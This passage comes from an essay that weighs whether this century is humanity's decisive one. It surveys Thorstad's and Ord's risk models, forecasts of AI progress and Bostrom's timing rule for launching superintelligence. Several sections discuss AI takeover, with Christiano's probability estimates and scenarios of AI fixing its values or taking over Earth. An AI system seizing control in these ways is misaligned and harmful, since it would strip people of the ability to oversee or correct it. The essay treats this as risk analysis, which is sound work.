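The 0.01% depends on treating all centuries alike, which Toby Ord disputed when MacAskill first published the argument as a blog post. Ord proposed a Jeffreys prior, a standard starting point for estimating an unknown probability. One way to apply it is to treat the decisive period as an event that has not happened yet and has the same unknown chance of starting in any century. After n centuries without it, the chance that it starts in the next one is

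0.5/(n + 1)

This method favours early centuries, because each century that passes without the event is evidence that the event is rare. MacAskill replied that the answer depends heavily on where the count starts. He also objected that the method would have predicted that the most influential people lived in the past, and that nobody would use it for other superlatives, such as the funniest person ever.

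MacAskill considers rapid growth the strongest argument for the hinge claim, because a fast-growing civilization gets through possible inventions quickly and is more likely in any given century to come across one that settles its future. Growth at today's rate cannot last much beyond 10,000 years, for the reasons Karnofsky gave, so the period of rapid growth can only be a small part of a long history.

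| Starting assumption | Chance that it is this century | Evidence needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 10,000 centuries is equally likely | 0.01% | 1,100 to 1 |
| Jeffreys prior, 2,000 centuries since the first humans | 0.025% | 440 to 1 |
| Jeffreys prior, 100 centuries since the first farmers | 0.5% | 22 to 1 |
| Jeffreys prior, 2 centuries since industrial growth began | 17% | none |
| 10% chance that it falls in a fast-growth period of 100 centuries | 0.1% | 110 to 1 |
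| 50% chance that it falls in a fast-growth period of 10 centuries | 5% | 2 to 1 |
| Only the next 10 centuries count, all equally likely | 10% | none |

The choice of starting point changes the answer by a factor of more than a thousand, which is more than most evidence could change it. I don't think any row is clearly correct, but there is a good case for using the last one for practical purposes, because few people could reliably pass money on for more than a thousand years. MacAskill accepts that this version of the question is the one that matters for action. He replies that our time is still unlikely to be the best of the ten centuries. That is true, but one in ten is far higher than one in a million trillion.

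Anyone who uses one of the fast-growth rows has already counted growth as evidence and can't count it again. Growth also doesn't show which fast-growing century is the decisive one. If there are ten of them and no other evidence to distinguish them, the chance that it is this one is at most 10%. MacAskill similarly says that growth suggests the most influential people may live within the next few thousand years, but not that they are alive now.

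### If the future might be short

In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, the philosopher Mogensen (2022) objects that MacAskill defines the claim so that it assumes a vast future. If we knew that trillions of people would follow us, preventing extinction this century would not be urgent. Parfit meant nearly the opposite, that humanity's survival is unusually uncertain now.

Once the length of the future is uncertain, the calculation changes. Let N be the number of centuries left, counting this one. The chance that this century is the most influential of them is the average of 1/N over the possible values of N, which can be very different from 1 divided by the average N. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this century is the last and a 90% chance that 10,000 remain. The average N is about 9,000, and 1/9,000 is 0.011%. But the average of 1/N is

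0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.0001 = 10.009%

Almost all of this comes from the possibility that no centuries follow this one, which would automatically make it the most influential century left.

Mogensen is right about the mathematics, but someone still has to show that the chance of extinction is anywhere near 10%. His correction also does little to support the version of the claim in which a permanent regime or an AI determines the future, because enormous numbers of people or digital minds might live under either. N would then be large even if this century were the decisive one.

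### Every view is strange

Karnofsky accepts that the hinge claim sounds absurd but denies that there is a more ordinary alternative. In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, he argues that this century could determine the future of the galaxy for tens of billions of years, and calls this view "wild". In an interview, *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he considers the more cautious view that a galaxy-wide civilization is 100,000 years away, and says that we would still be among the earliest intelligent life in the galaxy.

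A hundred thousand years is only a hundred-thousandth of ten billion, so the cautious view, like the hinge claim, puts us in a tiny and unusual group. Anyone who rejects the hinge claim for that reason alone should reject the cautious view too. They could suppose instead that humanity never leaves the Earth, or that we live in a computer simulation, but 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, says the simulation idea is hardly less weird.

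This is a good reply to someone who thinks the claim is too strange to consider. It is weaker against MacAskill, who agrees that we live unusually early and counts this in favour of the hinge claim. While civilization is small and on one planet, a given amount of money is a larger share of total wealth, and anyone can send a message to almost anyone else. But 100,000 years contain 1,000 centuries. If the decisive one is equally likely to be any of them, the chance that it is ours is 0.1%, and the evidence would still have to favour our century by 110 to 1.

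### What AI progress adds

Fast growth narrows the candidates to a group of centuries, but the arrival of machine intelligence might narrow them to one. How strong this evidence is depends on how likely the arrival would be in a century that was not decisive. If machines had a 50% chance of taking over research in a decisive century and a 10% chance in another fast-growing one, seeing it happen would multiply the odds that the century is decisive by 5. That would raise the probability from the 5% in the table to about 21%. If the two chances were equal, the probability would stay at 5%.

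Impressive AI is therefore evidence for the hinge claim only to the extent that machine intelligence tends to settle the future, which depends on whether small leads grow and end states last. MacAskill complained in 2020 that the case rested on informal arguments, with little data and few extrapolated trends. That is less true now, since METR has measured a doubling in the pace of progress at Anthropic, but there is still no comparable data on whether end states last.

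MacAskill seems to have changed his view considerably. In 2025 he estimated that about a third of the variance in the value of the future will disappear this century, which would make this century extraordinary. The estimate doesn't strictly contradict his earlier paper, because much could be settled at a time when an extra dollar achieves little. But someone who thought the hinge claim absurd would be unlikely to give that estimate.

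### Would later people spend the money better?

MacAskill's other main argument, which does not depend on the prior, is that if knowledge keeps growing, people in 2200 will presumably wish we had passed our money on to them. He asks us to imagine a well-educated European in 1600 who wanted to improve the long-run future. That person believed that witches could summon storms and that werewolves lived in Belgium, regarded slavery as natural, and could have done nothing about an asteroid. We would prefer them to have passed their money on to us. We might say the same of someone in 1970, when scientists had yet to develop the idea of nuclear winter and philosophers had barely begun to study the ethics of future populations.

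Investment returns strengthen the case for saving. At 5% a year above inflation, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If it grows one percentage point a year faster than the world economy, its share of that economy becomes seven times as large over the same period. MacAskill also gives an example in which we have a 60% chance of making the right decision and some later person has an 80% chance. Together, the larger share and the better judgement would make saving the money about ten times as useful as spending it today, ignoring the usual tendency of extra money to achieve less and less.

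But the savings are useless if someone or something settles the future first. The table shows how a yearly risk of that changes the comparison.

| Yearly chance that the savings come too late | Chance that they are still useful after 200 years | Expected value, if spending now is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 9.8 |
| 1% | 13% | 1.3 |
| 2% | 1.8% | 0.17 |

MacAskill accounts for this risk separately, as a discount rate, so the argument from growing knowledge is not enough by itself to show that people should wait. People who think the outcome will probably stay open for centuries should save, but those who expect AI to settle it within decades should save only briefly, if at all.

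Mogensen also doubts that influence has risen throughout history. If it has, our own time is the most influential so far, which is the sort of claim that MacAskill's first argument gives us reason to distrust. It would be odd, too, if earlier people, with more of history ahead of them, had less influence. Mogensen thinks this seems odd because the definition of influence excludes whatever people achieved by investing. The distinction between investment and direct influence is unclear, however. MacAskill counts time spent winning more people over to impartial altruism as investment, but treats shaping people's values in 1600 as a possible way of influencing the long run directly.

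A more practical objection is that the value of saving may have risen along with the value of spending. Suppose a given sum would have done one unit of good in 1900 and two in 2000, whether people spent or invested it. Influence would have doubled, but the doubling would give nobody a reason to save. That choice depends on how spending compares with saving at the same date, and MacAskill's history covers only spending at different dates.

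### The record of recent forecasts

How soon machine intelligence will arrive is partly a question for forecasters, whose record could be checked by late 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd reckons that anyone who read their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have done well.

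Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports less dramatic results for an earlier set of forecasts. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was close on most tests but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40%, median of one survey | 40.7% |
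| OSWorld (simple computer tasks), end of 2025 | 60%, median of the same survey | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32%, Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), end of 2026 | 23%, Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours, most forecasters | reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion, superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |

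Todd says he erred mainly because progress had sped up in 2024 and he could not tell whether this would last. He often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued.

AI's progress in mathematics surprised people most. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize class was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%.

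The scenario *AI 2027* was among the more accurate forecasts, though many people had thought it wildly fast. It was too fast on most measures. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on its numerical predictions was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. Its revenue forecast was too low, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion.

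These results may not carry over to the arrival of superintelligence. Most of the questions Todd scored are about tests with clear answers, the kind of work at which AI has improved fastest. Most forecasters also correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on employment or total output by now.

### Dates given in late 2026

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, publishes a forecasting model and revises it every few months. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Coding counts as automated when a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only a slight further change.

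Within a week of METR publishing its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather have it alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

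Lifland and colleagues take METR's figures to imply that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. When they kept only the simulated histories that matched this speed-up, the median date for the superhuman researcher became February 2027. That is the right procedure if the model is sound, but a result so unlikely under the model is also a reason to doubt it. They looked for what had gone wrong and reached no strong conclusion. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, though several rely on figures from the same company.

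Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that month. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that he began by saying there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning a world in which AI systems make the decisions and no person could stop them. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that a week later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than 1%. He also saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within that year unless the industry slows.

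If humanity had a 2.3% chance each year of leaving its present condition, it would have even odds of doing so within thirty years. Christiano's figure for takeover alone is more than four times that 2.3%.

Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said superintelligence is closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. Hinton understands the technology very well, but that doesn't always make his predictions about timing accurate. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still need them.

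Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who also worked on the estimates of research returns from Stockfish, makes the best-argued case for a longer wait. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that AI will set off an explosion in software progress within three years, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil doubts that AI working with a fixed stock of chips and data could keep improving itself by many orders of magnitude, and nobody has shown that it can. His median date for full automation is 2040. Patel, by contrast, writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expects superintelligence by 2030, though earlier in 2026 he would have said it was at least the better part of a decade away.

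Researchers have given later dates in surveys, but their answers depend on how the question is worded. In 2023, a large group gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When asked when machines could fully take over every occupation, they gave even odds by 2116. The two questions sound almost the same, so the 69-year gap suggests that many of the answers were not firm beliefs about a date.

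Nearly all these dates fall within this century, so the disagreement between Erdil and Kokotajlo hardly affects the question of whether this is the decisive century, but it matters a great deal to a government deciding whether it has one year to prepare or fourteen.

### Earlier decisive moments

People have often thought that their own time was the decisive one. MacAskill quotes Li Si, who in the third century BC urged the king of Qin to conquer his rivals at once because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Qin united China in 221 BC. Li Si was wrong about the dynasty, which fell about fifteen years later, but he had a point about the importance of the moment, since emperors ruled China for most of the next two thousand years.

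The atomic age produced arguments much closer to the present one. In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that, barring the unforeseeable, one of three things would happen before the end of the century: human life would end, civilization would collapse into barbarism, or a single government would rule the world and hold all the major weapons. He gave a short list of lasting outcomes and a deadline, and none of the outcomes came about. In 1960 the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow called it a certainty that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years, through war or accident. No nuclear weapon has since exploded in either.

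Predictions about AI have missed their dates too. Good's ultraintelligent machine did not arrive in the twentieth century, though Vinge's window runs until 2030. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists other misses, including Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction that machines would do any human work within twenty years and Marvin Minsky's 1970 prediction that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Because the archive collects failures, it cannot show how often such predictions fail. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) also counts successes. It found that one of five settled forecasts had come true, but five is a very small sample, and the site selects the most prominent forecasts.

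Some of the missed forecasts came true later. In 1958 Simon and Allen Newell predicted a computer chess champion within ten years, and it took 39. The ledger also lists as a miss the forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, a level Anthropic says its own codebase passed in 2026. For decades, famous forecasters expected AI too soon, but in the past two years most have expected it too late. We can't tell from these errors whether to move today's dates earlier or later.

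The historical record does limit how much weight the mere sense of living at a turning point can carry as evidence. Suppose thoughtful people would have that sense in any decisive century, and also in one ordinary century out of twenty. The sense would then be 20 times as likely in a decisive century as in an ordinary one, so having it would raise a prior probability that this century is decisive from 0.01% to about 0.2%, or from 5% to about 51%. If people have it in half of ordinary centuries, as seems more likely, it is only twice as likely in a decisive one. This limit doesn't apply to specific evidence, such as machines that carry out research, because Russell and Li Si had nothing like it.

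A danger may have been real even if it never came to pass. President Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If one person had put the chance at 30% and another at 1%, the peaceful outcome would favour the second estimate by only 0.99/0.70, or about 1.4 to 1. Ten years were enough to prove Snow wrong because he had called his prediction a certainty, but the peaceful end of the crisis is very weak evidence against Kennedy's estimate.

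## Is risk lower on the far side, and how much depends on that?

Surviving the arrival of machine intelligence gains humanity little if equally dangerous events keep following it, just as surviving the Cuban missile crisis would gain little if a crisis as dangerous came every few decades. If every century carried a 20% chance of extinction, humanity would survive only about four more centuries on average after getting through this one. Most people who think the present is very dangerous and the future could be vast therefore believe in what is known as the time of perils, the idea that the danger will fall, and stay low, once humanity gets through the next century or the next few.

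### From Sagan to Ord

The phrase "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), he imagined many planets on which a species discovers science and suddenly has the power to destroy itself. Some of these species set limits on what anyone may do and "safely pass through the time of perils", while the rest die out. Parfit wrote in 2011 that if people act wisely in the next few centuries, humanity will survive its most dangerous period and could then spread through the galaxy.

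Toby Ord stated the claim most fully in *The Precipice* (2020). In *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, a 2019 talk about the book, he says the danger began with the first atomic bomb. He puts the natural risk of existential catastrophe at no more than about 1 in 10,000 per century, and the total risk over the coming century at about 1 in 6. The largest parts of that total are AI that does not share human goals (1 in 10) and engineered pandemics (1 in 30). He puts nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that the numbers should show only the right order of magnitude.

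Ord argues that a risk as high as one in six per century can't last. At that rate, humanity would have even odds of surviving about 380 years and a 16% chance of surviving a thousand, so people will either reduce the risk or die out. The argument shows that the dangerous period is probably short, but not that it ends in safety.

In *The Precipice Revisited* (February 2024), he reviewed the estimates. He gave no new figures, because none had changed much relative to the rounding. He thought climate risk had fallen, since the worst emissions path now looked very unlikely and scientists had narrowed the range for how strongly the climate responds. Nuclear risk had risen with the war in Ukraine and the approaching end of the last arms treaty between the United States and Russia. The picture for pandemics and AI was mixed.

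He noted that language models were not inherently agents, so the classic story of a machine that pursues its goal against us did not directly apply. That point is less reassuring now, because by 2026 companies had turned such models into agents that did part of their research.

### Why high risk can make safety worth less

Thorstad (2023) shows how much depends on the fall in risk. The simple model he starts from in *High risk, low reward* is Ord's own. Suppose that each century humanity completes is worth v, that every century carries the same chance r of extinction, and that nothing of value happens afterwards. The expected value of the future is then

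v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

This is 4v if r is 20%, and 999v if r is 0.1%.

Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks alone. The chance of getting through the century rises by fr. Getting through it secures this century, worth v, and a future worth v(1 − r)/r, which together make v/r. The cut is therefore worth

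fr × v/r = fv

The level of risk cancels out, because a higher risk means there is more danger to remove but a shorter expected future to save. Halving a 20% risk is therefore worth half a century, the same as halving a 2% risk. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century. If someone instead removes a single percentage point, pessimism about the risk lowers the value of doing so, from half a century when the risk is 2% to a twentieth of a century when it is 20%.

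The cut is worth much more if the risk falls sharply after this century. Suppose the risk is r this century and a lower figure, s, in every later century. Getting through this century then secures a future worth v/s in total, so the cut is worth fv × r/s. If the risk falls from 20% to 0.01%, halving this century's risk is worth 1,000 centuries instead of half a century.

The fall also has to come soon. With N dangerous centuries, counting this one, the gain is

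fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s

The second part is the value of the long safe future, which falls by a fifth with each further century at 20% risk. The table gives the value, in centuries, of halving this century's 20% risk.

| Dangerous centuries, counting this one | Risk then falls to 1% | To 0.1% | To 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 80 | 800 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 41 | 410 |
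| 10 | 1.8 | 14 | 135 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 1.9 | 15 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same daily chance for a year. The first person has good reason to spend heavily on staying alive. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time they have left.

### If later centuries are worth more

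Later centuries might hold more people living better lives. Suppose the risk is 20% in every century and we halve it for this century only. If the value of a century grows in proportion to its number, so that the tenth is worth ten times the first, the reduction is worth 2.5 times as much as the present century. If value grows with the square of the number, it is worth 22.5 times as much, and with the cube about 300 times. Thorstad concludes that growth strengthens the case for reducing risk, but that pessimism about the level of risk still greatly weakens it.

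The growth in value that Thorstad considers starts slowly, which matters a great deal if humanity expects to last only a few centuries. A reader of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad's online summary of the argument, suggested that value might rise quickly and then level off, perhaps at more than a billion times today's level, once people use most of the Sun's energy. If that happened by next century, halving this century's 20% risk would be worth as much as 400 million centuries at today's level of value, even if the risk stayed at 20% in every later century. Thorstad replied that he had not explicitly considered growth of this shape. An intelligence explosion could produce it, but the 400 million figure depends on value rising roughly in line with energy use or the number of minds.

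### How far a small chance goes

Reducing the risk of extinction now can be very valuable even if the risk will probably stay high. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it drops to 0.01% per century from next century and a 99% chance that it stays at 20%. Halving this century's risk is then still worth about ten centuries of expected survival. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, suggests a 5 to 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. With the same risk levels, that would make the halving worth 50 to 100 centuries.

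Averaging risk and future value separately across possible worlds can greatly overstate the value of reducing risk, as another of Thorstad's readers pointed out. Suppose the world is equally likely to be one where the risk is always 20% per century or one where it is always 0.01%. The average risk this century is about 10%, and the average value of surviving it is about 5,000 centuries. Multiplying half the risk by that value gives 250 centuries as the value of halving the risk. But halving it is worth only half a century in either world. The figure of 250 is wrong because it combines the danger of one world with the long future of the other. The estimate should depend on the chance that a *single* world is dangerous now and safe later.

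Thorstad answers that it also matters whether risk stays low after it falls. If the risk drops to 0.01% but rises to 20% in every fiftieth century, halving today's risk is worth about 24 centuries, compared with 1,000 if the risk stays at 0.01%. He also thinks it would be unusual for a quantity that has recently risen to soon drop almost to nothing and stay there forever, so the claim that risk will do this needs a positive argument. A reader replied that the alternatives are odd too. The reader argued that risk must have been low for most of history, or we would not be here, so anyone who thinks it is high now already believes in one sudden change.

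### Wisdom, space and running out of inventions

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad finds this too vague to support a 2,000-fold fall in risk, from 20% to 0.01%. He uses unity as an example. A government that cared about everyone would have only twenty times as many people to protect as a country with 5% of the world's population, and fewer than seven times as many as China or India. One reader objected that engineers reduce the failure rates of planes and rockets by enormous factors. But engineers do this by crashing some and studying the wreckage, and nobody can test civilization that way.

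Settling space would spread humanity out so that one disaster could not kill everyone. Thorstad replies that this would protect mainly against natural disasters, and by Ord's figures, removing every natural risk would cut total risk by less than a thousandth. A few colonists on Mars would hardly stop a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth. Settling distant stars would offer better protection, but if it takes fifty centuries and each carries a 20% risk, humanity has about a one in 70,000 chance of surviving that long.

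Some readers thought people could leave the solar system within five to ten centuries, which would raise that chance to 33% if it took five centuries and 11% if it took ten. They added that a germ escaping from a laboratory on Earth would probably not reach Mars, and that settlements might protect well against whatever dangers remain after AI. Others feared that sending weapons between stars is easier than building trust across such distances.

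People might also run out of dangerous things to invent. If Bostrom is right that continued research eventually yields every important capability, a civilization that has survived them all would have no new dangerous technologies left to discover. Thorstad sees no reason to think that today's dangerous technologies will be the last, or that today's reckless leaders will be. Running out of inventions would also remove only passage risk, the danger of making a transition. Background risk would remain, just as the atomic bomb, built in 1945, was still dangerous during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962.

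### Buying safety

The most developed argument that risk will fall is economic. As people get richer, another holiday adds less to their lives, while they have more to lose by dying. They should therefore spend a growing share of their wealth on safety. Aschenbrenner worked this out in an early draft, in which risk first rises with growth and then falls.

Thorstad had two main objections to the draft. The first was that it treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas pessimists worry about technology. The second was that it assumes society spends its money as well as possible, although safety benefits everyone and each country would rather let others pay for it. He adds that safety research can itself be dangerous, because anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it.

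Trammell and Aschenbrenner answer the first objection in their later paper. Let A be the level of technology, which limits how much the world could consume, and x the share of that limit it actually consumes after paying for safety. The yearly hazard is

constant × A^α × x^β

Here α is above zero, so new technology makes the world more dangerous if nobody responds. β is larger than α, so people could reduce the danger by holding their consumption steady and spending all further gains on safety. Whether they choose to spend enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. If γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same benefit, and if it is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before. When society chooses x optimally, humanity has some chance of surviving man-made dangers forever only if γ is above 1. The planner in the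 model needs no special concern for the distant future.

In their example, γ is 1.5, technology grows by 2% a year and today's hazard is 0.1% a year. The hazard rises for about 25 years and then starts to fall, and the chance of surviving for ever is about 65%. But in the long run the hazard shrinks by only 0.4% a year, so it would take about 1,800 years to get from its peak to 0.01% per century. A period of risk that long would ruin the case for safety if the risk stayed at 20% per century throughout, but here it starts lower and keeps shrinking.

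### When faster growth is safer

The total risk is the sum, over all levels of technology, of the yearly hazard at each level times the years spent there. If the hazard depends only on the level, doubling the speed of progress halves the time spent at each level and so halves the risk there. In the example, a jump forward of ten years raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. A temporary burst of growth improves the chance of survival only if the hazard falls fast enough for the total risk to be finite, and otherwise makes no difference.

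It also requires protective technologies to speed up along with the dangerous ones. Danger might grow with technology while safety measures, such as treaties, improve only as time passes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that faster progress can then turn a finite total risk into an infinite one, which reduces the chance of survival to zero.

Risk may come instead from the act of developing something new. Suppose the hazard rises with the speed of progress to the power ζ. Doubling the speed then multiplies the total risk on that stretch by 2^(ζ−1), so it halves the risk if ζ is 0, leaves it unchanged if ζ is 1 and doubles it if ζ is 2. Once a well-run society has begun paying for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as

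ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1)

With their numbers the limit is 5, which is very generous. They acknowledge that this relies partly on safety measures that cover any number of experiments at once, such as testing wastewater for new germs. Protective equipment is different because each laboratory needs its own.

Thorstad's objection about policy still stands, and they accept that bad enough policy could reverse their result. A comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion of the early draft, sharpens the objection. Countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and that fear doesn't fade as they get richer. AI companies are racing while their revenues grow at record speed, so wealth alone has not made them cautious. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that if AI takes on fixed values before people notice that growth is raising the danger, the spending on safety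 may never happen.

### Does AI end the danger?

A superintelligence might foresee dangers before anyone built the technology behind them. AI systems might also enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years, as one of Thorstad's readers suggested. AI is the most direct route to a drop in risk as large as the table requires, but *High risk, low reward* leaves it out. Thorstad says in a note that it raises too many questions for one paper, and he told his readers that this makes it important to get the claims about AI right. His argument therefore doesn't refute the turning-point argument, but it makes that argument depend almost entirely on claims about AI.

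For AI to end the danger, it must keep good values for an extremely long time, and the systems humanity sends to other stars must not attack each other. The reply in *Extinction risk and longtermism* treats superintelligence as a single trial that humanity either survives or doesn't. That fits a world where one system wins and then keeps watch over the others better than it fits one where companies release a new model every few months. If each of ten generations carried a 2% risk, the total risk would be about 18%. The trials would stop only once AI could reliably check its successors or people stopped building new ones.

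AI could also start a second period of danger by speeding up other dangerous inventions. If it packed ten centuries of them, each century with a 20% risk, into this one, the risk this century would be 89%. If risk then fell to 0.01% per century, halving this century's risk would be worth about 4,500 centuries, compared with 135 if the same inventions were spread over a thousand years. The gain is larger because people alive now would face the whole danger and could act on all of it, though they would have far less time to work out how.

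### A better future instead of a longer one

A world that AI guards against every catastrophe could still be a terrible place. Ord calls one such outcome a "world in chains", in which a totalitarian government rules permanently. Thorstad's simple model leaves this outcome out because it treats every existential catastrophe as extinction.

The transition could therefore matter by changing what the surviving centuries are like. Suppose people's choices now make every century after this one 10% better, while the risk of extinction stays the same throughout. The improvement is worth 0.1 × v(1 − r)²/r. The table compares this value, measured in centuries, with the value of halving this century's risk and of an improvement that loses half its effect every century.

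| Risk in every century | 10% better for good | 10% better at first, half fading each century | Halving this century's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

If the risk stays at 1% per century, making every future century a tenth better is worth about twenty times as much as halving this century's risk. If it stays at 20%, the same improvement is worth little, because humanity would probably last only a few more centuries. Thorstad makes the same point, and expects high risk to reduce the value of most efforts to help the distant future.

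The room for improvement may also be much larger than a tenth. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and a surviving future would on average be 7.5% as good as it could be, the middle of MacAskill's range. Removing all the risk would raise the expected value of the future by a quarter. Raising the average quality from 7.5% to 9.4% would have the same effect. Nobody knows which is easier, and people agree far more readily that extinction is bad than on what would make a distant century better.

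The value of improving the quality of the future also depends much more on whether the change lasts than the value of preventing extinction does. Someone who prevents extinction this century has saved every later century humanity reaches, even if everyone forgets what they did. But if an improvement adds a tenth to the value of this century and loses half its effect every century, its total value is never more than a fifth of a century's, however safe the world becomes.

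## What to do during the transition

If the arrival of machine intelligence is even partly a turning point, people have to decide how fast to go through it. They could hurry, slow down, stop, or try to make the present position safe enough to stay in for a while. The choice depends largely on how the passage risk of going ahead compares with the background risk of waiting.

### A rule for waiting

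Let s be the chance that the transition ends in catastrophe if people make it now, and m the chance of a catastrophe from other causes in each year they wait. Going now gives a chance of survival of 1 − s. Waiting a year gives (1 − m)(1 − s′), where s′ is the passage risk a year later. When m is small, the delay raises the chance of survival if

s − s′ > m(1 − s)

If the passage risk s is 20% and the annual background risk m is 0.1%, a year's delay is worth it if it lowers the passage risk by more than 0.08 percentage points, to below 19.92%. Even if the background risk were ten times as high, the delay would only have to lower the passage risk by more than 0.8 points.

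Delay eventually stops being worthwhile, because each further year removes less passage risk. If each year of work removes a tenth of the remaining risk, starting from 20%, the best time to go ahead is after about 29 years, when the risk has fallen to 0.9%. If each year removes only a hundredth, the best time is after about 79 years, at a risk of 9%. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that people who care only about their own survival should accept larger risks, so spreading safety techniques may not always make the world safer.

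The rule assumes that s falls during the wait and that m stays the same. If existing AI raised m to 2% a year by helping to start wars or spread weapons, the 29 years would shrink to about two. And s could rise if careful developers stopped while careless ones carried on. It could also rise if chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, because progress might then come in a rush when the pause ended.

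### If only people alive today count

An 80-year-old is unlikely to survive a 29-year wait. Someone who wants as many people alive today as possible to survive the transition has to add ordinary deaths to m. About 62 million people die each year, roughly 0.8% of the world's population. Adding this to a background risk of 0.1% raises m to 0.9% and the threshold to 0.72 percentage points.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, has worked out this way of counting in most detail. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and prefers risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence arrives and goes well, medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and they live another 1,400 years on average. Launching at once then raises life expectancy if

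(1 − s) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

People can also launch later, so Bostrom asks how long they should wait. Let k be the rate at which safety work shrinks the passage risk (about 0.105 if it removes a tenth each year), m₀ the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400). The wait that gives the longest expected lives is

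(1/k) × ln[s(m₀ + k)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or no wait at all if this comes out negative.

| Share of passage risk removed each year | Best wait if s starts at 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | 14 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits mostly make sense when safety work moves at a moderate pace, because very fast work is soon finished and very slow work achieves little while people keep dying.

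These results are sensitive to how people value distant years. In the case with a 50% risk and 1% progress, the best wait rises from zero to 29 years if people discount the future by 3% a year. It falls back to zero if life after the launch is also twice as good as life now.

The death rate matters at least as much. A constant 2.5% a year fits an average of 40 remaining years of life, but it implies about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. The real number is lower because most people now alive are young and will die decades from now. The table shows how the rule changes with the death rate.

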